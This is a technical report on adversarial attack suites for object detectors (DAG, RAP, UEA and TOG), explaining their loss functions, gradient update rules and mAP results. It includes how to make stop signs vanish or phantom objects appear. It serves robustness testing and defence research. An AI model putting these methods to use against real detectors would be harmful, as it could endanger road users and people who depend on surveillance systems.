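# Adversarial attack suites for testing the robustness of object detectors

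## How object detectors work and where they can be attacked

An object detector is a program that finds the objects in an image and returns, for each one, a rectangular box around it, a class name such as "car" or "person", and a score. Self-driving cars use detectors to find traffic signs, and surveillance systems use them to spot intruders. Most modern detectors are deep neural networks, and as with other such networks, a small, carefully chosen change to the image can ruin their output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these altered images "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

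An adversarial attack suite is a set of methods for altering a detector's input to cause errors. Each method has its own goal, such as making objects disappear from the output or adding detections of objects that are not in the scene. A tester runs the methods under one protocol to measure the detector's robustness. TOG (targeted adversarial objectness gradient) was the first suite to cover four such goals on both of the main detector types of its day. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran it against three families of detector in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*. Following one image through a detector shows what such a suite exploits.

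### From pixels to a short list

Take a street photograph with a car and a stop sign in it, much like the example images of Chow and colleagues. The detector first turns the pixels into a large number of candidate boxes. Chow and colleagues write the $i$-th candidate as

$$\hat{o}_i = (\hat{b}^x_i,\ \hat{b}^y_i,\ \hat{b}^w_i,\ \hat{b}^h_i,\ \hat{C}_i,\ \hat{p}_i)$$

The first four numbers are the box's centre coordinates, width and height. $\hat{C}_i$ is the objectness score, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely the box is to contain any object. The last entry, $\hat{p}_i$, is a list of probabilities, one for each class the detector can predict.

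Detectors predict far more candidate boxes than there are objects in an image. YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) divides the image into cells using three grids of different fineness and predicts three boxes in each cell. For an image of 416 by 416 pixels, the grids have 13, 26 and 52 cells a side, which makes 10,647 boxes. *Daedalus* (2019), a paper on attacking the filtering of boxes, gives the same total. With 80 classes, each box has 85 numbers: four for position, one for objectness and 80 for the classes.

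Two filters then cut the thousands of boxes down to a handful. The first is the confidence threshold, which discards every box with a score below a fixed value. Several roughly correct boxes around the stop sign usually remain, so the second filter, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes the duplicates. NMS usually measures how much two boxes overlap by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. At a shift of 50 pixels, it falls to 0.33.

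NMS works class by class (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection*, 2024). It keeps the highest-scoring box, discards every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. For example, the detector might put three closely overlapping boxes on the stop sign, with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, one box on the car with 0.88, and one on a hedge with 0.10. A score threshold of 0.5 removes the hedge, and NMS removes the two weaker boxes on the sign, leaving the stop sign at 0.95 and the car at 0.88.

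Both filters are hard cut-offs, so an attack can hide the stop sign by pushing the scores of all three boxes just below the threshold. Whoever runs the system chooses that threshold. The Faster R-CNN detector tested by Chow and colleagues has a default of 0.70, while another detector, SSD, was introduced with a threshold of 0.01, which was already enough to filter out most of its boxes. The same altered image can therefore hide an object at one setting but not at another.

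### One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors

YOLOv3 is a one-stage detector: it predicts boxes and classes in a single pass through the network. "Single-shot" and "one-shot" are other names for the same design, and "one-shot" has that sense here. (Nguyen and colleagues also use "one-shot" for an attack that gets a single attempt at altering the image, which has nothing to do with the detector's design.)

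SSD, short for "single shot multibox detector", is also one-stage (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015). For an image of 300 by 300 pixels, it starts from 8,732 default boxes of fixed shapes and positions and predicts corrections to each. It has an extra "background" class instead of a separate objectness score, and a box with no object in it should get a high background score. To hide objects from SSD, an attack therefore has to change the class scores. After prediction, SSD discards boxes that score below 0.01, uses NMS to remove those whose IoU with a higher-scoring box is above 0.45, and keeps the top 200 detections.

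A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) first slides a small region proposal network over a map of image features. At each position, the network predicts an objectness score and a coordinate correction for each of nine reference boxes, called anchors. A typical image of 1,000 by 600 pixels yields about 20,000 anchors. NMS at an IoU of 0.7 reduces these to about 2,000 proposals, and at test time the 300 highest-scoring ones go to the second stage, which classifies them and refines their boxes.

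The first stage gives an attacker an additional target, because an object that doesn't get past it cannot appear in the output. Ren and colleagues measured how much the first-stage scores matter by dropping them and picking proposals at random. Accuracy on a standard test fell from 56.8 to 51.4 points with 300 proposals, but hardly changed with 1,000. An attack can do more harm than random selection because it can push the regions with real objects to the bottom of the ranking.

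The third design is the detection transformer. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, DETR, which has neither anchors nor NMS. It has 100 slots, called object queries, and each outputs either one box with a class or the label "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one slot, so a second slot on the same object counts as an error. The slots also exchange information through the transformer's attention layers, which lets the network suppress duplicates by itself. To check this, Carion and colleagues added ordinary NMS after each layer of the decoder, the part of the network that fills the slots. NMS helped after the first layer, where duplicates are still common, but slightly lowered accuracy after the last ones, where it deleted correct boxes. This report treats DETR separately from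 one-stage detectors, although some taxonomies group them together, because an attacker has no NMS to subvert and cannot make DETR produce more than 100 boxes per image.

| Detector | Type | Candidate boxes | Score for "any object" | NMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (416 × 416) | one-stage | 10,647 | separate objectness score | yes |
| SSD300 | one-stage | 8,732 | background class | yes |
| Faster R-CNN | two-stage | about 20,000, of which 300 reach stage two | objectness score in stage one | on the proposals and on the final boxes |
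| DETR | transformer | 100 | "no object" class | none |

### Turning the training loss against the detector

A detector learns from images on which people have drawn the correct boxes. For each training image a loss function measures how far the predictions are from those boxes, and training adjusts the network's weights to bring the loss down. Chow and colleagues write the loss as a sum of three terms:

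$$L = L_{obj} + L_{box} + L_{class}$$

The objectness term penalises a high objectness score where there is no object and a low score where there is one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) gives a form in which a box that should contain an object adds $-\log \hat{o}$ to the loss, where $\hat{o}$ is the box's objectness score, and a box that should be empty adds $-\log(1-\hat{o})$. A box on the stop sign adds 0.11 to the loss if its score is 0.9 and 2.30 if its score is 0.1. The box term grows with the error in the coordinates. The class term works like the objectness term but uses the probability of the correct class.

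These loss terms apply to different sets of boxes. Redmon and Farhadi explain that in YOLOv3, a candidate box that training has not matched to a real object incurs only the objectness loss, so the box and class losses apply only to the few matched candidates. Because the objectness term affects thousands of boxes at once, it is the natural target for an attacker who wants to make objects appear or disappear in large numbers. SSD and DETR have no objectness term, but the background or "no object" part of their class term serves the same purpose.

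Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, that is, how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The same calculation can just as well give the gradient with respect to the pixels. An attack uses this second gradient. It holds the weights fixed and changes the image, usually to make the loss go up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two activities into one formula:

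$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is the image, $y$ is the correct answer and $\delta$ is the change to the image. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network to withstand it.

The set $S$ contains the changes the attacker may make. Without a limit, an attacker could hide a stop sign by painting the whole image grey. The most common limit is an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$, which lets every pixel value change by at most $\epsilon$. Chow and colleagues report a largest change of 0.031 for TOG on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Other limits bound the total size of the change (L2) or the number of altered pixels (L0).

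To find a damaging change within the budget, most attacks of this kind take projected gradient steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The attack runs the current image through the detector, computes the loss and finds its gradient with respect to every pixel value. It uses only the sign of each gradient, moving each value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any value that has moved beyond the budget to the nearest allowed value, and the attack repeats these steps on the new image. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel value of 120 rises to 128 in four steps and stays there if its gradient remains positive. The older fast gradient sign method takes only one step, of size $\epsilon$.

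Using only the sign of the gradient gives the best single step under this budget. For a small change $\delta$, the loss rises by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for the $i$-th value. With every $|\delta_i|$ at most $\epsilon$, this sum is largest when each value changes by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels has 519,168 such values, and although each contributes very little, together they can change a score substantially. This fits the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they are nearly linear.

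Mądry and colleagues restarted the multi-step attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. But they tested classifiers on small images of digits and everyday objects. A detector adds thousands of boxes and two hard filters, so a high loss does not necessarily change the final list of detections in the way the attacker intended.

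### What the attacker knows

All of this requires the detector's weights. An attack with full access to them is called a white-box attack. A black-box attack doesn't use them. The attacker may be able to send images to the detector and see its outputs, or may compute the altered image on another model, called a surrogate, and hope it also works on the target. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. Winter and colleagues call the cases in between grey-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

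Research on adversarial examples has examined transfer between models from the beginning. Szegedy and colleagues trained six networks to read handwritten digits and, for each one, computed altered digits that fooled it every time. The same images caused errors in 2% to 87% of cases on the other five networks. A transfer score therefore depends heavily on which surrogate model the tester picks, while a white-box score measures robustness against an attacker with the most knowledge possible.

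### Scoring a detector

The standard measure of a detector's accuracy is mean average precision (mAP), and a stronger attack lowers it more. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with the true box reaches a set level, often 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds.

Suppose a test set contains four stop signs and the detector returns five boxes with that label. The table ranks the boxes by score, and each row gives the precision and recall for all boxes up to and including that row.

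| Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.60 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the mean, over evenly spaced recall levels, of the best precision available at each level or higher. With four levels, at 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, the values are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0, so the AP is 0.69. The last value is 0 because the detector never finds the fourth sign. Real benchmarks use more levels. The mAP is the mean of the APs of all classes. If cars were the only other class and had an AP of 0.81, the mAP would be 0.75, or 75 on the percentage scale that most papers use.

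Two public collections of labelled photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO, supply most of the test images. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes and about 11,000 images. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reports that COCO has 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects, and an average of 7.7 objects per image, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC. Detectors commonly train on 80 of COCO's classes.

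PASCAL VOC and COCO also score detections differently. PASCAL VOC counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, whereas COCO's main score averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On COCO images, YOLOv3 scores 57.9 under PASCAL VOC's rule and 33.0 under COCO's. The earlier box that was 20 pixels off has an IoU of 0.67, so it passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.75. An attack that only shifts boxes slightly sideways therefore looks harmless under PASCAL VOC's rule but serious under COCO's.

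### Four ways to fail

An image classifier gives the whole picture one label, so an attack on it succeeds only if it changes that label. A detector has to get the number of objects, their positions and their labels right, and an attack can corrupt any one of these while leaving the others intact. Chow and colleagues sort attacks by four goals, which the photograph of the car and the stop sign illustrates.

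- An untargeted attack accepts any error. The sign may vanish, the car may turn into a boat, or boxes may appear in the sky, and the outcome can differ from one image to the next.
- A vanishing attack makes the detector miss objects. The list for the photograph comes back empty.
- A fabrication attack makes it report objects that are not there, often in large numbers.
- A mislabelling attack keeps the boxes and changes the names. In the example of Chow and colleagues the stop sign becomes an umbrella, and the car, which the attack leaves alone, is still a car.

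*TOG* (2020) presented vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks on YOLO and SSD. If a car relies on the detector, a vanishing attack that hides a stop sign could send it through a junction, while a fabrication attack that adds a phantom pedestrian could make it brake for no reason.

The mAP obscures these differences. In the worked example, the AP for stop signs falls to 0 whether a vanishing attack removes all five boxes or a mislabelling attack renames them all as umbrellas. If a fabrication attack adds six false stop signs with scores of 0.99 and leaves the original boxes alone, the detector still finds three of the four signs, but the AP falls from 0.69 to 0.23. If the false boxes have scores below 0.60 instead, the AP stays at 0.69 even with a thousand of them, because they all rank behind the last correct box. Redmon and Farhadi complained that only the ranking within each class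 matters to mAP, and this is one reason why attack suites also count successes separately for each goal.

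## The first attacks, built for two-stage detectors

The earliest general attacks on detectors, including DAG, RAP and UEA from 2017 and 2018, did not let the attacker choose among these four failures. These three all work on Faster R-CNN but target different parts of it. DAG targets the class scores of the second stage, RAP targets the region proposal network, and UEA mainly targets the backbone, which turns pixels into the image features both stages use.

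### DAG: a wrong label for every proposal

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an attack based on the fact that a two-stage detector runs an image classifier on each region proposal. To fool the detector, a single change to the image has to disrupt all of those classifications at once.

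The attack first gives each proposal $t_n$ two labels: $l_n$, the true class of the object it covers, and $l'_n$, a wrong one. The wrong labels come from a random shuffle of the class list, new for each image, in which no class keeps its place. If the shuffle sends "car" to "boat", then "boat" becomes the wrong label for every proposal on every car in that image. The loss over all $N$ proposals is

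$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n)\right]$$

where $X$ is the image and $f_c(X, t_n)$ is the raw score of class $c$ for proposal $t_n$, before the detector converts scores into probabilities. A proposal with a raw score of 6 for "car" and 1 for "boat" adds 5 to the loss. DAG lowers the loss, which pushes the true class down and the wrong one up. Iteration $m$ changes the image as follows:

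$$r_m = \sum_{t_n \in T_m}\left[\nabla_{X_m} f_{l'_n}(X_m, t_n) - \nabla_{X_m} f_{l_n}(X_m, t_n)\right], \qquad X_{m+1} = X_m + \frac{\gamma}{\lVert r_m\rVert_\infty}\, r_m$$

$X_m$ is the current image, $\nabla_{X_m}$ is the gradient with respect to its pixels, and $T_m$ is the set of proposals that the detector still classifies correctly. The norm $\lVert r_m\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in $r_m$. Dividing $r_m$ by this value and multiplying by $\gamma = 0.5$ changes the most affected pixel value by 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 255, and all others in proportion.

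DAG has no fixed perturbation budget and runs until $T_m$ is empty or 150 iterations have passed. Against a Faster R-CNN with the VGG16 backbone, it needed 41 iterations on average. A run of that length can change each pixel value by at most about 21 intensity levels.

Faster R-CNN poses a difficulty that image classifiers do not, because it computes its proposals from the image. Altering the image produces new proposals, which the second stage may classify correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore loosen the non-maximum suppression of proposals when choosing which to attack. They raise the IoU limit from 0.70 to 0.90, which removes only near-duplicates and increases the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. Most possible new proposals are then only a few pixels from one that the attack already covers. From this set, DAG keeps the proposals that have an IoU above 0.1 with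 a real object and a score above 0.1 for its class. The mAP after the attack falls as the suppression is loosened.

The main experiment used the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. DAG cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone from 69.14 to 5.92, and with the smaller ZFNet backbone from 58.70 to 3.61. Adding the 2012 training images raised the VGG16 model's mAP on clean images to 72.07, but its mAP under attack fell to 3.36. As a control, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which preserves its size but destroys its pattern. The first VGG16 model still scored 68.68 on those images, so the damage comes from the pattern rather than the amount of noise.

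### RAP: spoiling the proposals

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, moved the attack one stage earlier, to the proposal network. Their method, RAP, ignores class names and tries to leave the second stage without usable proposals. Because many detectors use one of a few standard proposal networks, an attacker who knows that network might not need to know the rest of the detector.

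RAP adds two losses together. The first, the label loss, concerns the objectness score $s_j$ of each of the $m$ proposals:

$$L_{label} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \log(s_j)$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if proposal $j$ has an IoU above 0.1 with some real object and a score above 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Lowering this loss lowers the scores of the good proposals. The second, the shape loss, concerns the corrections that the network predicts to each anchor's centre, width and height:

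$$L_{shape} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \sum_{k=1}^{4} (d_{j,k} - \tau_k)^2$$

For proposal $j$, the four values $d_{j,k}$ are the predicted corrections to the centre's two coordinates, the width and the height. The four $\tau_k$ are absurdly large corrections, all set to 100,000. Pulling the predictions towards them spoils the box even where the objectness score stays high. Each iteration takes a step down the gradient of the sum:

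$$g_t = \nabla_{I_t}(L_{label} + L_{shape}), \qquad I_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(I_t - \frac{\lambda}{\lVert g_t\rVert_2}\, g_t\right)$$

$I_t$ is the image after $t$ iterations, $g_t$ is the gradient, $\lVert g_t\rVert_2$ is its Euclidean length, and $\lambda = 30$ is the step length. The clip function keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. The attack ends after 210 iterations, or earlier if no good proposals remain or if the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality, falls below 30 decibels. That limit corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 brightness levels.

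With these settings, the gradient of the shape loss with respect to a predicted correction has a magnitude of about 200,000, while that of the label loss with respect to a score is at most 2.5, because only scores above 0.4 count. If the code follows the formulas, the shape loss determines the direction of almost every step, so RAP's results are mostly evidence about that loss.

Li and colleagues tested RAP on 3,000 random images from the COCO 2014 validation set. With VGG16, the mAP of Faster R-CNN at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 59.2 to 5.1, whereas random noise only lowered it to 58.7. With the much deeper ResNet-152 backbone, mAP fell somewhat less, from 64.8 to 17.3. The results gave weaker support to the idea that attacking the proposal network alone would work against any proposal-based detector. The mAP of R-FCN, a two-stage detector not used to compute the perturbations, fell only from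 60.1 to 47.0 when Li and colleagues added up scaled perturbations from five different proposal networks.

### UEA: one pass through a generator

Both methods start a new optimization for every image. Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, timed DAG at 9.3 seconds per image, so a 100-frame video would take more than 15 minutes. Their alternative, Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), trains a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs an altered one. Once trained, the generator needs only a single forward pass per image, which takes about 0.01 seconds.

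The generator learns from a weighted sum of four losses. One comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell altered images from originals and so pushes the generator towards natural-looking output. (This pairing is known as a generative adversarial network.) Another penalises the difference in pixels between the original and the altered image. The third is DAG's loss, applied to proposals with scores of at least 0.7. The fourth is new, and its target is the backbone:

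$$L_{Fea} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert A_m \circ (X_m - R_m)\rVert_2\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over training images, and the sum runs over $M$ backbone layers (two in the experiments). $X_m$ now stands for the features that layer $m$ computes from the image. $R_m$ is a fixed array of random values of the same size, and $\circ$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. Minimising the loss replaces meaningful features with random ones.

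The attention weights $A_m$ concentrate this effect on objects. For each pixel, UEA takes the 300 highest-scoring region proposals, adds up the scores of those that cover the pixel, and divides by the number of proposals. It then rescales the resulting map to the size of layer $m$. A pixel on a car lies inside many high-scoring proposals, so it gets a large weight, while a pixel in empty sky gets almost none.

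Wei and colleagues trained the generator to attack Faster R-CNN, using 5,011 PASCAL VOC 2007 images, then tested it on the same 4,952 images that Xie and colleagues had used. They also ran SSD300, which they had not used in training, on the altered images.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN (mAP) | SSD300 (mAP) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70 | 68 | – |
| DAG | 5 | 64 | 9.3 s |
| UEA | 5 | 20 | 0.01 s |

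DAG hardly affected SSD300, while UEA removed most of its accuracy. A generator trained without the feature loss did well against Faster R-CNN but had only a limited effect on SSD300, so the feature loss accounts for UEA's stronger effect on SSD300. Wei and colleagues suggest that UEA should work on a large class of detectors, since most have a backbone. But their Faster R-CNN and SSD300 both use VGG16, so the experiment shows only that the attack transfers between two detectors with the same kind of backbone.

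### What depends on the detector's design

As originally described, DAG, RAP and UEA cannot run directly on one-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD, which have no region proposal network. DAG takes its targets from that network, RAP attacks its outputs, and UEA uses the network's proposals for both the DAG loss and the attention weights. Chow and colleagues therefore list all three as applicable only to Faster R-CNN among the detector families they test. UEA was used against SSD only by transfer, with images generated to attack Faster R-CNN.

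Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, later ran DAG and RAP on one-stage detectors also, with a budget of 8 steps on SSD, YOLOv3 and two relatives of SSD. DAG reduced the detectors' mAP to between 0.1 and 0.4, and RAP reduced it to between 6.6 and 8.7. They must have used the attacks' losses without the original steps for handling proposals. SSD scores the same default boxes in every image, so it has no proposal stage to loosen and no new set of proposals to guard against. RAP's two terms have counterparts in SSD's background score and box corrections. DAG and RAP thus depend on two-stage design in how they pick the boxes to attack, while the gradients they use exist in any detector that scores boxes.

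This adapted DAG has since become a common test of SSD. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) reports that it cut SSD's score from 77.5 to 4.9 after 150 iterations, and *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from 78.7 to 0.0 after 100 iterations with an L2 budget of 3. These figures are compatible with the 64 in the table above because Wei and colleagues computed DAG on Faster R-CNN and then tested the images on SSD, whereas the later tests computed it on SSD itself.

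A problem similar to DAG's difficulty with fresh proposals arises in detectors without anchors. CenterNet, for example, finds each object as a point on a map of scores. *Category-wise Attack* (2020) describes changing the class of every detected point, after which CenterNet found the same object at a neighbouring pixel. *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (2023) concludes that attacks such as DAG and UEA cannot be applied directly to these designs.

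In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection, that DAG needs the true class of each object, which an attacker may not know. This matters less in a benchmark, where the test images come with labels, but it does rule out unlabelled images. Zhang and Wang, for example, left out the PASCAL VOC 2012 test set because they lacked the annotations needed to generate attacks.

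### One attack, several failures

DAG assigns each proposal a particular wrong label, but uses it only to give the gradient a direction. It stops working on a proposal as soon as the true class no longer has the highest score, whichever class has overtaken it. Its effect on the final output is therefore untargeted, although the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* classes DAG as a targeted attack because of the assigned labels.

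After some iterations, the proposal that began with raw scores of 6 for "car" and 1 for "boat" might have 3.2 for "car", 3.0 for "boat" and 3.4 for "bus", with all other classes far behind. It would then drop out of $T_m$, even though the attack was aiming for "boat". The three scores convert to probabilities of about 0.33, 0.27 and 0.40. With a confidence threshold of 0.3, the detector would report a bus, which is a mislabelling, while with a threshold of 0.5 it would report nothing and miss the car. The class list in DAG's definition also includes "background", so in some images the assigned wrong label means "no object".

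RAP and UEA also do not specify which kind of error the detector should make. In Li and colleagues' examples of RAP, one detector misses a person, while another names its object correctly but draws a misshapen box. In five example images from Wei and colleagues, SSD300 attacked with UEA detects nothing in three and makes wrong detections in two. Faster R-CNN attacked with DAG detects nothing in two of the images and assigns wrong labels in the other three.

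Part of the reason is that the branches for classes and boxes share a backbone. Zhang and Wang attacked SSD through its class loss alone and found that the boxes also became less accurate, while attacking the box loss also harmed classification. In one of their examples, an attack on the class loss limited to 2 steps caused a wrong label, missed objects and false detections.

This is a serious defect for a tester who wants to know how easily a detector misses pedestrians. Wei and colleagues count an attack on an object as successful if the detected box overlaps the true one too little or has the wrong class, so a missed pedestrian and a pedestrian labelled as a dog count the same. The tester can't solve this by counting only the missed pedestrians afterwards, because DAG may have stopped once the label changed, when a few more iterations aimed at hiding the person would have succeeded. The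 share of missed objects under DAG can therefore understate how vulnerable a detector is to a vanishing attack.

Testing with separate attacks can reveal differences that don't show up in a single untargeted score. Lébé and colleagues ran DAG and TOG's vanishing and mislabelling attacks on LipSSD, a version of SSD designed to limit how much its class scores change when the image changes. Its mAP fell from 56.6 on clean images to 25.7 under DAG, 37.4 under the vanishing attack and 52.0 under the mislabelling attack.

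## One update rule for four attack goals

TOG has a separate attack for each kind of failure, all built from one update rule. A tester switches between goals by changing which objects the loss treats as correct and whether the attack raises or lowers the loss. Its developers published two formulations in 2020. *TOG*, a technical report from April, has vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks. In July, Chow and colleagues added the untargeted attack and based vanishing and fabrication on the objectness loss alone. A further paper, *Adversarial Objectness Gradient Attacks in Real-time Object Detection Systems* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), calls the collection a "suite" and adds a version that confines the change to a small visible patch.

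### The rule and the loss

Each step of an attack changes the image as follows:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[x'_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x'_t} L^*(x'_t,\ O^*)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'_t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps. $O^*$ is the target list of objects, with their boxes and class names, and $L^*$ is the attack's loss, computed as if that list were the correct answer. As before, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ keeps every pixel value within the budget $\epsilon$.

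This update is the projected signed gradient step of Mądry and colleagues with a minus sign in place of the plus. Their attack increases a loss measured against the correct answer, while TOG usually decreases a loss measured against a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. When a goal requires increasing the detector's loss, $L^*$ is the negative of that loss, so the same update works.

*TOG* starts from the unaltered image and stops when it reaches its goal or after ten steps, whereas Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from random points within the budget. The report introduces the task as a search for the smallest change that produces the target detections, but the update rule only caps the change and does not minimize it. The attacks therefore alter almost every pixel. In the July experiments, all targeted attacks altered between 93% and 99% of pixels.

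For YOLOv3, the loss has four parts:

$$L = \sum_i m_i(-\log \hat{C}_i) + \lambda_{noobj}\sum_i (1-m_i)\left(-\log(1-\hat{C}_i)\right) + \lambda_{loc}\sum_i m_i d_i + \sum_i m_i k_i$$

The sums run over all candidate boxes, and $\hat{C}_i$ is the objectness score of candidate $i$. The switch $m_i$ is 1 if the candidate is responsible for an object on the target list and 0 otherwise. The term $d_i$ is the squared error in the box's position and size, and $k_i$ is the error in its class probabilities. The constants $\lambda_{noobj}$ and $\lambda_{loc}$ weight the terms for empty boxes and coordinates, respectively.

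In normal training, the list contains the objects that people have marked in the image. The attacks substitute other lists:

| Attack (July version) | Target list | Loss | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| untargeted | the real objects | full | up |
| vanishing | empty | objectness only | down |
| fabrication | empty | objectness only | up |
| mislabelling | the same boxes with new names | full | down |

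The update rule doesn't use region proposals, so it works on both one-stage and two-stage detectors. Vanishing and fabrication also need no annotations, since their target is an empty list. For mislabelling, the April version takes the detector's output on the clean image and changes the class names. Pham and colleagues' objection to DAG, that an attacker may not know the true classes, therefore doesn't apply to these three attacks.

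### An empty list, in two directions

With an empty target list, no candidate is responsible for anything, so every $m_i$ is 0. Three of the four parts of the loss disappear, leaving only the penalty on boxes that should be empty:

$$L_{\emptyset} = -\sum_i \log(1-\hat{C}_i)$$

The constant $\lambda_{noobj}$ still multiplies this sum in the full loss, but it does not affect the attack because the sign function discards positive factors.

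$L_{\emptyset}$ is small when all objectness scores are near 0 and large when many are near 1. A vanishing attack descends it, so the image changes in whatever way brings the scores down:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[x'_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x'_t} L_{\emptyset})\right]$$

A fabrication attack climbs the same loss, bringing the scores up:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[x'_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x'_t} L_{\emptyset})\right]$$

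The sum has to cover all candidates, not just those in the final output, because of non-maximum suppression (NMS). In the earlier example, three overlapping boxes on the stop sign had scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. If an attack pushed down only the box at 0.95, the sign would still be detected, since NMS would then keep the one at 0.90. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, call this "detection regeneration". When they test attacks that hide people from YOLOv8, they count a person as missed only if no remaining "person" box has an IoU of 0.5 or more with the original box. The empty target addresses regeneration by treating all three stop sign boxes as mistakes.

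Hiding objects and creating false ones are less symmetrical than they look from the formulas. YOLOv3 keeps a box if its objectness multiplied by its highest class probability exceeds the confidence threshold. A low enough objectness score therefore hides an object whatever its class probabilities are, but creating a detection also requires a high enough class probability. A box with an objectness of 0.99 and a highest class probability of 0.3 scores only 0.297.

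The fabrication loss has no term that raises class probabilities, so it depends on some class already being probable. YOLOv3's training may help the attacker because the class loss skips boxes without an object, so the network never learns to give low class probabilities on empty background. In practice, the objectness loss is enough. Chow and colleagues found that fabrication greatly increased the number of detections on YOLOv3, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN.

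### Which boxes move first

A small calculation shows how the gradient divides its effort among the boxes. Suppose a detector has just two candidates, one on the stop sign with an objectness score of 0.9 and one on a hedge with a score of 0.1. Against the empty target, the loss (with natural logarithms) is

$$L_{\emptyset} = -\ln(1-0.9) - \ln(1-0.1) = 2.303 + 0.105 = 2.408$$

Almost all of it comes from the stop sign. To see how it changes with the image, one more step is necessary. YOLOv3 predicts objectness by logistic regression, which means that the network outputs an unbounded number $z$, the logit, and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

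$$\hat{C} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of 2.20, and 0.1 to −2.20. Substituting this into the loss for one box gives a simple derivative:

$$-\ln(1-\hat{C}) = \ln(1+e^{z}), \qquad \frac{d}{dz}\ln(1+e^{z}) = \frac{e^{z}}{1+e^{z}} = \hat{C}$$

The gradient on each logit is thus the box's own score, 0.9 for the sign and 0.1 for the hedge. By the chain rule, the gradient for a pixel value $x_j$ is a weighted sum over the boxes, with these scores as weights:

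$$\frac{\partial L_{\emptyset}}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i \hat{C}_i\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}$$

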